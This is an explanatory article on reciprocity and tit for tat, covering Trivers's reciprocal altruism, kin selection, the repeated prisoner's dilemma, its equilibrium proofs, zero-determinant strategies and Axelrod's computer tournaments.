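# Reciprocity and tit for tat: when helping others pays and when freeloaders exploit it

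## The problem of costly help and the idea of repaying it

Reciprocity means helping those who help you or others, and withholding help from those who do not. Biologists, economists and psychologists study it because it offers an answer to the old puzzle of why a person or an animal would give something up to help a non-relative. Its best-known rule, tit for tat, is to cooperate at first and then copy the other player's last move. The main threat to reciprocity is freeloaders (economists call them free riders), who accept help and give none in return.

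### A small favour, written as a game

When someone cooking in a shared kitchen asks for a knife that is out of reach, passing it takes the helper a few seconds and saves the cook a walk across the room. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, a study of video recordings from eight cultures on five continents, found that people ask for such small favours very often and mostly get them, and that those who decline normally give a reason. The people in the recordings knew one another, though, and some were relatives, so their helpfulness has several possible explanations.

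Van Lange and Bergmann (2026), in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, point out that many daily acts of help, such as paying a compliment or lending a hand with a task, give the recipient more than the helper gives up. Two people who trade such favours both end up better off.

In the donation game, a simple model of costly help, the helper loses c and the other player gains b, with b > c > 0. Each player decides whether to help (cooperate) or refuse (defect) without knowing the other's choice. Suppose c is 1 and b is 3. If both help, each gets b − c, which is 2. If both refuse, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other player gets 3.

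If the other player helps, refusing brings 3 and helping brings 2. If the other player refuses, refusing brings 0 and helping brings −1. Refusing is better by c in both cases, and if the two never meet again, a player who helps cannot recover that difference later. A player who cares only about these payoffs therefore refuses. If both do so, each gets 0, when each would have received 2 if both had helped.

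Natural selection produces the same problem. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) analyzed a population in which everyone meets everyone else equally often and payoffs determine how many offspring each individual leaves. If 51 of 101 individuals are helpers, with the costs and benefits above, a helper can receive help from 50 others and averages 3 × 50/100 − 1 = 0.5. A refuser can receive help from all 51 and averages 3 × 51/100 = 1.53. Refusers average more than helpers whatever the mix, so they multiply until no helpers remain, and the average payoff falls from 2 in a population of helpers to 0 in a population of refusers. Costly help therefore needs some further mechanism to survive.

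The donation game shows what a purely self-interested player would do, so it is a useful baseline for asking what repetition adds, but it does not predict how people actually behave. Van Lange and Bergmann describe experiments in which a participant picks one item from a set containing, for instance, two green apples and one red. When participants believe that someone else will choose after them, around 70% or more take a green one and so leave the next person a choice. They do this with no prospect of repayment, though they give up very little.

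### The prisoner's dilemma

The donation game is the simplest case of the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story behind the name, in which the police offer each of two prisoners leniency for testifying against the other. In any prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the payoffs below in his computer tournaments.

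| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets R = 3, B gets R = 3 | A gets S = 0, B gets T = 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets T = 5, B gets S = 0 | A gets P = 1, B gets P = 1 |

The letters stand for the temptation to defect (T), the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the punishment for mutual defection (P) and the "sucker's payoff" of the lone cooperator (S). A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. For repeated play, theorists usually also require 2R > T + S. Otherwise, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating. Here, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

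With these payoffs, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator (5 instead of 3) but only 1 point against a defector (1 instead of 0), whereas in the donation game the gain is always c. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) calls this special case "equal gains from switching" and writes it as R + P = T + S. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not satisfy this equation, since 3 + 1 is 4 and 5 + 0 is 5, so a theorem that relies on equal gains may not hold for them.

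### What changes when the players may meet again

Flood and Dresher had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play a hundred rounds of their game, and the pair often cooperated. When John Nash heard the results, he remarked that rational behaviour over many rounds can differ from rational behaviour in one.

Theorists usually describe the prospect of further rounds with a continuation probability, δ, which is the chance after each round that the same two players will meet again. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a pair plays once if δ is 0 and ten times on average if δ is 0.9. When δ is above 0, neither player knows which round will be the last, so a player who defects can never be certain that the other will have no chance to retaliate.

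A strategy, in this setting, is a complete rule for when to cooperate, given everything that has happened so far. Three of them recur throughout the literature. Always defect never cooperates, whatever the other player does. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever. The difference between tit for tat and grim trigger shows up only after something has gone wrong. Suppose a partner cooperates in every round except the second:

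| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Tit for tat | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | defect | defect |

After a single defection, tit for tat defects once and then cooperates again, while grim trigger defects in every later round. Both are what *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) calls "nice" strategies, meaning that they are never the first to defect.

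Against this partner, who never retaliates, always defect earns the most, with 21 points over the five rounds, compared with 18 for grim trigger and 14 for tit for tat. It does worse against a partner who retaliates. Over ten rounds with tit for tat, always defect earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while a second tit-for-tat player would have earned 30. How well a strategy does therefore depends on the strategies it meets, and two ideas from game theory help make this precise.

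A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. It is an equilibrium for two players to always defect, however likely they are to meet again, because a player who started to cooperate would bear the cost of helping and get nothing back. It can also be an equilibrium for both to play tit for tat if δ is high enough, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

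An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, built their biological model of the repeated prisoner's dilemma around this concept. They asked how reciprocity could get started in an asocial world, hold its own among varied strategies, and resist invasion once established. A strategy that resists invasion when common may still have trouble spreading when rare. For example, a lone tit-for-tat player among unconditional defectors scores 9 points in ten rounds, because it scores nothing in the first, while the defectors score 10 with one another.

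### Trivers's argument

The idea that repayment could explain costly help in nature owes most to the American evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers. His paper *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) set out a model of how selection can favour help between unrelated individuals and work against those who fail to return it. Skeptic's obituary, *Robert L. Trivers, Evolutionary Biologist Who Transformed the Science of Social Behavior* (2026), places it among four of his papers from 1971 to 1974 that changed how biologists understood cooperation and conflict.

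His first example was a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody jumps in. A rescuer runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning, in which case both die. If the rescue is an isolated event, the rescuer takes this risk and gains nothing. But if their positions are later reversed and each tries to save the other, each cuts his chance of dying from one in two to about one in ten, with one-twentieth coming from his turn as rescuer and one-twentieth from his turn in the water. This is the donation game with the two favours separated in time.

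The delay is what creates the opening for freeloaders, since the man on the bank can simply walk away when his turn comes. Trivers therefore asked under what circumstances helpers would, on balance, end up exchanging help with other helpers. He named three conditions:

- Individuals must have many chances to help over a lifetime.
- They must deal repeatedly with the same small set of others, so that a favour has time to come back and a refusal has consequences.
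- Partners must face similar needs, so that each can give the other roughly equal benefits at roughly equal cost.

Living long and staying in one place help to satisfy the first two conditions. A steep dominance hierarchy makes the third harder to meet, because a strong animal can take what it wants from a weak one and needs the weaker animal's favours less.

Trivers also distinguished two ways of cheating. A gross cheater gives nothing back, so the victim is clearly worse off and has every reason to stop helping. A subtle cheater reciprocates, but gives less than the partner would have given if their positions were reversed. In the earlier example, where the helper gives up 1 and the recipient gains 3, a partner who regularly returns only 2 is being unfair, but the helper still gains 1 each time and would lose that by ending the exchange. This makes subtle cheating harder to deter. It is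 also harder to detect, because spotting it means comparing the sizes of favours given at different times and in different forms.

Trivers then proposed that natural selection had shaped human emotions to regulate exchange. Liking draws people towards partners who will probably return help. Gratitude makes recipients want to repay a favour, especially when the giver sacrificed a lot. Moral anger, which he called "moralistic aggression", stops a generous person from giving more to a cheater and may frighten the cheater into behaving better. Guilt prompts a cheater to make amends before the partner ends the relationship. But once these emotions guide behaviour, a cheater can profit by faking them, and selection should then favour people who can detect the pretence. Trivers expected people to distrust help given without real feeling, because a merely calculating helper is less dependable later.

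The paper's conditions for stable exchange follow from a fairly explicit model, but its account of the emotions is an interpretation, supported by psychological experiments that other people had run for other purposes. That account shows how guilt or gratitude could benefit the person who feels it, but not that either evolved for that reason. The paper's two non-human cases, fish that clean parasites off larger fish and the warning cries of birds, have not held up equally well, and biologists still dispute how much reciprocity there is among animals.

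### Telling reciprocity apart from other kinds of help

Everything so far concerns direct reciprocity, which means helping someone because of how that person has treated you. Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because of how that person has treated others. In the kitchen, a helper who passes the cook the knife because he washed her dishes yesterday is reciprocating directly. If she has never dealt with him but passes it because she has heard that he helps everyone, she is reciprocating indirectly. *Richard Dale Alexander* (Strassmann and Queller, 2026) credits Alexander, a biologist at the University of Michigan, with the theory of indirect reciprocity, in which reputation holds a network of cooperators together.

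Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency. Under indirect reciprocity, the two parties need never meet again, and the recipient need never be able to repay the helper. It also requires much more information. Direct reciprocators can get by on memory of their own dealings, but indirect ones depend on observation, gossip and some shared standard for judging what they hear. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes that standard as a social norm, which includes a rule for revising a donor's reputation after each observed act. The norm has to cover awkward cases, such as whether refusing to help a known freeloader should count against the person who refuses.

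Generalized reciprocity is a looser rule that doesn't require keeping track of individuals. Someone who has received help from anybody becomes more likely to help anybody else. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity and generalized reciprocity decision rules* treats generalized reciprocity as separate from direct reciprocity and from favouring kin.

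Help given to kin can evolve without repayment because relatives share genes. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection can favour a costly act if r > c/b, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is the probability that the two share a given gene by descent. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8, which is why the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river for "two brothers or eight cousins". With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the rule favours helping a sibling but not a cousin. According to *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, most network studies of human cooperation find that kinship is an important predictor of who cooperates with whom, but the networks extend well beyond relatives.

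Some help benefits the helper immediately. A man who clears snow from a shared path so he can get to work also helps his neighbour, and he would do it even if the neighbour never helped him. Biologists call this by-product mutualism. It involves no dilemma, because helping is already the better choice within a single round, and freeloaders are no threat to it. All these kinds of help can look alike. Two sisters who regularly share food may be favouring kin, repaying each other or doing both, and a tally of who gave what to whom is not enough to tell which.

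Researchers have studied these questions with several kinds of evidence. Mathematical proofs can establish which payoffs and probabilities of meeting again make conditional help stable, given a model's assumptions. Computer tournaments and simulated evolution are better for finding which rules prosper in a mixed population, although the answer depends on which rules take part. Experiments can test whether real people follow any such rule, because the researcher can fix the payoffs and the chance of a further meeting. Experimenters have used this control to study pairs and groups, memory for past favours, judgements about a helper's motives, and the effect of reputation. Their subjects usually play for small sums and for an hour or so, so researchers also benefit from observing soldiers, food sharers, lenders and users of file-sharing networks, even though many causes operate there at once.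 Studies of animals provide evidence on whether reciprocity can work without language or explicit agreements.

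## What mathematical proofs show about repeated cooperation

Two players can deter each other from defecting only if they are likely enough to meet again. Mathematical proofs can establish how likely that must be because they specify the payoffs, the continuation probability δ and the available strategies. Most of the classic proofs also assume that players care only about their own payoffs and never make mistakes.

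### How likely the next meeting must be

Suppose B plays grim trigger. If A always cooperates, A gets R in every round. The chance of a second round is δ, the chance of a third is δ², and so on, so A's expected total is R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If A defects in the first round, A gets T once. B then defects in every later round, so A does best by defecting too and getting P in each of those rounds. A's expected total is then T + δP/(1 − δ).

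Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. A defector gains 2 points at once and loses 2 points in every later round. When δ is 1/2, the expected number of later rounds is one, so the gain equals the expected loss. Waiting before defecting doesn't help, because the expected future looks the same after every round of mutual cooperation.

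In the donation game, T is b, R is b − c and P is 0, so the condition becomes δ ≥ c/b. If the helper loses 1 and the other player gains 3, the chance of another meeting must be at least one in three. The condition closely resembles Hamilton's rule for helping kin, with the probability of meeting again in place of the probability of sharing a gene.

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) derive the threshold from grim trigger because it punishes defection as strongly as possible. If δ is too low for grim trigger, no other strategy can keep two self-interested players cooperating in every round. Milder strategies may need a higher δ.

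Tit for tat is milder, and its willingness to forgive gives A another option. A can defect in the first round, cooperate in the second while B retaliates, and then defect again once B has returned to cooperation. A's payoffs run T, S, T, S and so on, with an expected total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good as this when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is 2/3, which is higher than the threshold for grim trigger. When δ is 0.6, a player facing tit for tat expects 7.5 points from always cooperating, 6.5 from always defecting and about 7.8 from alternating between defection and cooperation. Tit for tat therefore deters constant defection at that value, but not alternation. In the donation game, both thresholds are c/b.

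A cannot beat all of these with some other pattern, because tit for tat responds only to A's last move. A is therefore always in one of two situations: B is about to cooperate, or B is about to defect. The best choice in each situation does not depend on how the players got there, so there are only three patterns to compare: cooperating throughout, defecting throughout and alternating. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996), a review of the theory, accordingly gives the condition for tit for tat as the larger of the two thresholds above.

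### Starting from a population of defectors

When δ is 0.9, both thresholds are comfortably met, and the expected totals are as follows:

| | Playing against tit for tat | Playing against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat earns** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect earns** | 14 | 10 |

A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating would get about 26 points against tit for tat, so no strategy beats the 30 points from always cooperating with it. Tit for tat and always defecting are each a Nash equilibrium when everyone plays them, and a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors scores 1 point less than everyone else.

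Axelrod and Hamilton showed in 1981 that a small cluster can succeed where a lone individual fails. Suppose that tit-for-tat players are very rare but that a fraction p of each one's meetings are with others of the same kind. Each then earns 30p + 9(1 − p) on average. The defectors almost never meet them, so a defector earns about 10. The cluster does better when

30p + 9(1 − p) > 10,

which means p > 1/21. Fewer than 5% of a reciprocator's meetings need to be with another reciprocator, because the 20 extra points from one such meeting make up for losing 1 point in each of twenty others. The requirement rises as future meetings become less likely. At δ = 2/3, the lowest value at which tit for tat is an equilibrium with these payoffs, the fraction is 1/7.

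Defectors cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players by clustering in the same way. A defector earns 14 from each tit-for-tat player and 10 from each fellow defector, so it averages at most 14, well below the 30 that tit-for-tat players earn from each other.

If everyone instead meets everyone else at random, the same payoffs favour tit for tat once it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. It is hard for tit for tat to reach that share from nothing. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that kinship could have given it a start, since relatives often live near one another and have a genetic reason to help anyway. The calculation shows that a little clustering would be enough, but not that any real population had it.

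### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

All of this depends on the players not knowing which round will be the last. Suppose both know they will play exactly ten rounds. Both defect in round ten because there are no later rounds to influence. Nothing they do earlier can change that, so neither gains by cooperating in round nine. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round. Theorists call this argument backward induction. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, point out that its conclusion does not depend on the exact payoffs or the number of rounds.

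The argument assumes that players would act rationally at every point, including points they never expect to reach. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, notes that the result holds even without this assumption, since every Nash equilibrium leads to mutual defection in every round. If anyone cooperated in an equilibrium, there would be a last round in which this happened. A player who cooperated in that round could instead defect then and in every later round. This would bring an immediate gain and no later loss, because both players were going to defect from then on anyway, so the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

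This conclusion is fragile, though. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and three co-authors showed that cooperation can return if players are slightly unsure about each other. Suppose A and B will play twelve rounds, and A thinks there is a 5% chance that B plays tit for tat and a 95% chance that B always defects. Against tit for tat, A would earn 36 points with grim trigger and 16 by always defecting, a difference of 20. Against a constant defector, grim trigger earns A 1 point less than always defecting, because A cooperates in the first round. The expected gain is 0.05 × 20 = 1 and the expected loss is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so A does better to start by cooperating. The advantage grows in a longer game.

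That example oversimplifies B's behaviour. A selfish B who understands A's reasoning would act like a reciprocator until the end is close, because an early defection would reveal that B is not one and A would stop cooperating. Kreps and his co-authors proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the initial doubt, but not on the length of the game. So in a long enough game, the players cooperate most of the time even though they know when it will end. Rossetti and Hilbe mention that the same doubt can also arise because mutation may occasionally introduce conditional cooperators into a population.

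Limited reasoning can have a similar effect. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes work on players whose strategies are machines with few internal states. A machine with too few states cannot count to the last round, so it cannot single out that round for defection, which removes the first step of the backward argument.

### The folk theorem

When the last round is unknown, the problem is that there are too many equilibria. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, covers every pair of average payoffs that two players could produce by some pattern of play and that gives each of them more than P. For any such pair, some Nash equilibrium produces it if δ is high enough.

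In James Friedman's 1971 proof, players punish any departure from the agreed pattern by returning to the equilibrium of the one-round game. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a more general version that covers games where harsher punishments are possible. Harsher punishments add nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player can always get at least P by defecting.

The theorem covers some very unfair patterns as well as steady cooperation. Suppose A cooperates in every round while B cooperates only in odd-numbered rounds, and both will defect for ever if either departs from this. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, A expects about 15.8 points and B about 39.5. A would prefer the 30 points from full cooperation, but defecting in the first round would give A 5 points and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 14. Defecting in the second round would leave A even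 further behind what carrying on would bring. So A, if self-interested, keeps to the arrangement, and B has no reason to change it.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ. So the theorem allows full cooperation, no cooperation and nearly everything in between, and it gives no reason to expect one over another. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches". Rossetti and Hilbe add that the continuation probability some equilibria need may be too high to occur in practice.

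Limiting how much players remember narrows the possible equilibria somewhat, but cooperation is still only one of them. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) considers strategies in the donation game that respond only to what both players did in the previous round. Earlier work had found just four types of equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy of this kind. In the first three, the players always cooperate, always defect or take turns cooperating. The fourth type consists of "equalizers", strategies that hold the other player's score at a fixed level whatever that player does.

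### How unconditional helpers let defectors in

Biologists hoped that evolutionary stability would rule out many of the possible strategies. A common strategy is evolutionarily stable if any rare alternative scores less against it than the common strategy scores against itself. If those scores tie, the alternative must score less against itself than the common strategy scores against the alternative.

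Tit for tat fails this test because of unconditional helpers, who always cooperate. When everyone plays one of these two strategies, everyone cooperates in every round and earns 30, so selection favors neither. In a finite population, the number of unconditional helpers can then rise and fall by chance, a process called neutral drift.

With δ at 0.9, a rare defector earns 14 points from each tit-for-tat player and 50 from each unconditional helper. If x is the share of unconditional helpers, the defector averages 14 + 36x, which exceeds the 30 points that everyone else earns once x is above 4/9. A defector therefore can't invade a population made up only of tit-for-tat players, but can invade once enough helpers who don't retaliate have replaced them. According to *Game theory in biology*, researchers noticed fairly soon after Axelrod and Hamilton's paper appeared that tit for tat was not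 evolutionarily stable.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that no pure strategy, meaning one that involves no randomness, can be evolutionarily stable if future meetings are likely enough. Tit for tat therefore shares its weakness with every other pure strategy. They concluded that this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about how reciprocity evolves.

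Brembs illustrates their argument with two variants of tit for tat. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Suspicious tit for tat defects in the first round and copies the other player from then on. Imagine a population that mostly plays tit for tat, with a few players of each variant. Tit for tat and tit for two tats do equally well with each other, since neither defects first, but they fare differently against a suspicious player:

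| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected total at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat's payoff | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | about 23.7 |
| Tit for two tats' payoff | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |

A suspicious player defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit for tat retaliates against that first defection, and the two players take turns defecting from then on. Tit for two tats lets the first defection pass, so both players cooperate from the second round on. As long as mutation keeps producing a few suspicious players, tit for two tats has an advantage over tit for tat and spreads without relying on chance.

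The general proof works because any pure strategy produces only one sequence of moves when played against itself. A second strategy can make the same moves along that sequence, and so tie with the first, but differ everywhere else. Which of the two does better then depends on how they treat a third strategy, and there is always a possible third strategy that favours the second. Brembs reports that Lorberbaum extended the result in 1994 to strategies that involve chance. The proof for pure strategies requires error-free play, and *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable when players sometimes make mistakes.

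García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that no equilibrium is safe from a two-step invasion like the one above if the continuation probability is large enough. For every equilibrium, some neutral strategy can drift in and give an advantage to a second strategy that could not have invaded on its own. This matters because the population may not return to where it started. Greater intelligence or a longer memory would not prevent these invasions, because the result holds however complicated the strategies are.

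The same process can also lead out of defection. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example that begins with everyone defecting. Suspicious tit for tat can drift into this population because it defects first and then copies the other players' defections. A newcomer then arrives who cooperates in the first two rounds and copies the other player after that. With δ at 0.9, the newcomer earns 27 points from each suspicious player, who copies its first cooperative move, and about 8 from each constant defector. The rest of the population earns 10. The newcomer earns more than the rest once suspicious players make up slightly more than a tenth of the population.

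Theory therefore predicts that populations will move between cooperation and defection over long periods without settling permanently on either. It does not predict how long each period will last, because that depends on which new strategies mutation produces and how often. A proof that a population can move from one to the other gives little information about how soon it will.

### Strategies that fix the relation between two scores

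The computational biologist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can impose a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores, no matter what strategy the other uses. The result surprised game theorists because people had already studied the game for sixty years. Press and Dyson called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their algebra where a determinant, a number calculated from a grid of other numbers, becomes zero.

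The mathematician Ethan Akin later developed a simpler derivation. It starts with a player A who responds only to the previous round. A's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating: p₁ after both players cooperated, p₂ after only A did, p₃ after only B did and p₄ after neither did. Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the shares of rounds with these four outcomes over a very long game.

A cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Another way to count is to ask how often A cooperates in the round after each outcome, which gives p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. The two counts cover the same rounds apart from the first and the last, so in a long game they must agree:

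(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

B's behaviour affects the four shares, but this equation holds whatever B does. A's average score is a weighted sum of the same shares, 3v₁ + 0v₂ + 5v₃ + 1v₄, and so is B's, 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 0v₃ + 1v₄. A can therefore choose the four probabilities so that the left side of the equation becomes a combination of the two scores, and that combination must then equal zero.

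For example, A can cooperate with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3. The numbers that multiply the four shares are then −1/3, −1, 2/3 and 1/3. Each equals (2 − B's payoff in that outcome)/3. It follows from the equation that B's average score is exactly 2, whatever B does. A's strategy is one of the equalizers among the equilibria above.

Tit for tat has the probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the multipliers are 0, −1, 1 and 0. These equal A's payoff minus B's payoff in each outcome, divided by 5, so by the equation, the two average scores must be equal. This also follows from the rule itself, because a tit-for-tat player defects against a cooperating partner only in return for an earlier defection. The number of times each player has exploited the other can therefore never differ by more than one, so their total scores differ by at most 5 points, which is negligible in a long game.

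Player A can also use this method for extortion, by making its own gain above P a fixed multiple, χ, of B's gain above P. With χ = 3, one suitable set of probabilities is 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. If B always cooperates, B averages about 1.91 and A about 3.73, so A's gain above 1 is three times B's. If B always defects, both end up with 1. B does best by cooperating every time, even though most of the benefit goes to A. Setting χ to 1 gives the equal scores of tit for tat, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* also notes.

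Press and Dyson compared B's position to that of the second player in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. B will accept the unfair split if B only adjusts to earn as much as possible. But if B recognizes what A is doing, B can make extortion unprofitable by refusing to cooperate, though this lowers both players' payoffs. The algebra cannot determine whether A then gives way, because that depends on bargaining.

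The paper's title suggested a more sweeping victory than this, and press coverage encouraged the impression. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, complained of hype and misinterpretation. An extortioner is sure of doing at least as well as its partner, but its own payoff can still be low. When two extortioners meet, each demands a larger gain than the other, and both demands can be met only if neither gains anything above P. A population of extortioners would therefore earn no more than a population of defectors. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* cites later work in which extortion could help cooperation get started but was never a stable outcome of evolution.

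### Which equilibrium players will reach

The existence of several equilibria does not determine where a population or a pair of players will end up. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, note that the usual concepts of stability do not explain how a population arrives at any of them.

Adding a rule for how strategies change makes it possible to work out where they end up, but the result depends on where they start. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports results for a donation game in which the recipient gained ten times what the helper gave up, and strategies changed in small steps towards higher payoffs. Of 6,561 starting points, 1,835 led to full cooperation, 1,375 to full defection and the other 3,351 to neither.

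Whether players end up cooperating also depends on how they revise their strategies. McAvoy and colleagues simulated pairs of players who repeatedly made small changes to their own strategies and kept those that raised their own payoff. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority settled on mutual defection. When one player instead tried to raise the pair's combined payoff while keeping the two payoffs close, most pairs ended up cooperating. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of this game, so equilibrium analysis alone could not have distinguished the two cases.

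People also can't be sure what the other person will do. The grim-trigger threshold of 1/2 applies when A is certain that B will start by cooperating. If A suspects that B may always defect, A also has to consider the loss from cooperating alone, P − S, which isn't part of that threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore reject economists' common assumption that players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it. In the experiments they reviewed, many people defected even where the proofs allowed for cooperation.

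## What computer tournaments and simulated evolution show

Proofs show that many strategies can be stable, but they don't show which would earn the most against a mixture of others. To find out, Robert Axelrod invited people around 1980 to write programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Later researchers let successful strategies multiply and mutate, which turned the tournament into a simulation of evolution.

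### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod's 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation* describes both tournaments. For the first, he invited mainly people who had published on game theory, and he received 14 programs from five academic disciplines. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against one that moved at random. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the program with the highest average score won.

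The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted the winner, tit for tat, which was the simplest program and averaged 504 points a match. Two players who cooperated throughout would have earned 600 each, and two constant defectors 200 each. The top eight programs were all nice, or at least did not defect until the last couple of rounds, and they averaged between 472 and 504. The best of the other programs averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points from each other, so their ranking depended mainly on their scores against the other programs.

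One especially important opponent was a program by the psychologist Leslie Downing, which estimated how its partner responded to cooperation and defection, then chose the moves with the highest expected long-run score. It began by assuming that partners did not respond at all, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for tat retaliated but soon cooperated again, so Downing's program calculated that cooperating would score higher, and tit for tat averaged 597 points against it. Grim trigger, entered by James Friedman, who had used that threat in his 1971 proof, never cooperated again after a defection and averaged 207 against it.

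A program by the mathematician Johann Joss shows how much a few unprovoked defections could lower both players' scores. It played tit for tat, except that it defected a tenth of the time after its partner had cooperated. In one match against tit for tat, it made its first unprovoked defection in round 6. Tit for tat retaliated in round 7, Joss's program retaliated in round 8, and the two took turns defecting until round 25, when Joss's program made another unprovoked defection. From then on, both defected in every round. Tit for tat finished with 236 points and Joss's program with 241, each less than half of what it would have scored if both had always cooperated.

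Axelrod concluded that even experts had been too competitive and too slow to forgive. Tit for two tats, a more forgiving strategy, would have won the tournament. He had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program to show the format, but nobody submitted it.

He gave this analysis to everyone who entered the second tournament, which he also advertised in journals for users of small computers. He received 62 programs from six countries, and the random program brought the field to 63. This time the entrants did not know how long a match would last, so they could not plan a defection for the final round. The matches averaged 151 rounds.

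Some entrants concluded that forgiving programs do better, and others wrote programs to exploit the forgiving ones. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, which came only 24th. One of the programs that exploited it was Tester, which defected in the first round to test its partner's reaction. If the partner ever retaliated, Tester cooperated and then played tit for tat for the rest of the match. Otherwise it soon began to defect in every second round. Tit for two tats never punishes isolated defections, so from that point Tester averaged 4 points a round against it, while tit for two tats averaged 1.5. Tester finished 46th, because it lost more points when other programs retaliated than it gained from the forgiving ones. Rapoport resubmitted tit for tat, and it won again.

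Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It is nice, so it doesn't start conflicts. It retaliates at once, which discourages further defections, and it forgives after a single retaliation, which lets cooperation resume. It is also clear, so another player can easily recognize the rule and see that cooperating with it earns the highest score. Tit for tat can never outscore its partner, but it did well overall because most of its partners ended up cooperating with it.

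Axelrod also simulated a long series of further tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank according to its score. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about two hundred generations. By then the programs it exploited were dying out, and by generation 1,000 Harrington's program had disappeared too. Tit for tat led throughout and was still growing at the end. The simulation never introduced new strategies, so this result applies only to competition among the submitted programs.

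### Whether another scoring system would have changed the winner

Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalyzed the scores from the first tournament. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of these tournaments. A program by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%, and one by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport, which had come sixth in the original tournament, won 25%.

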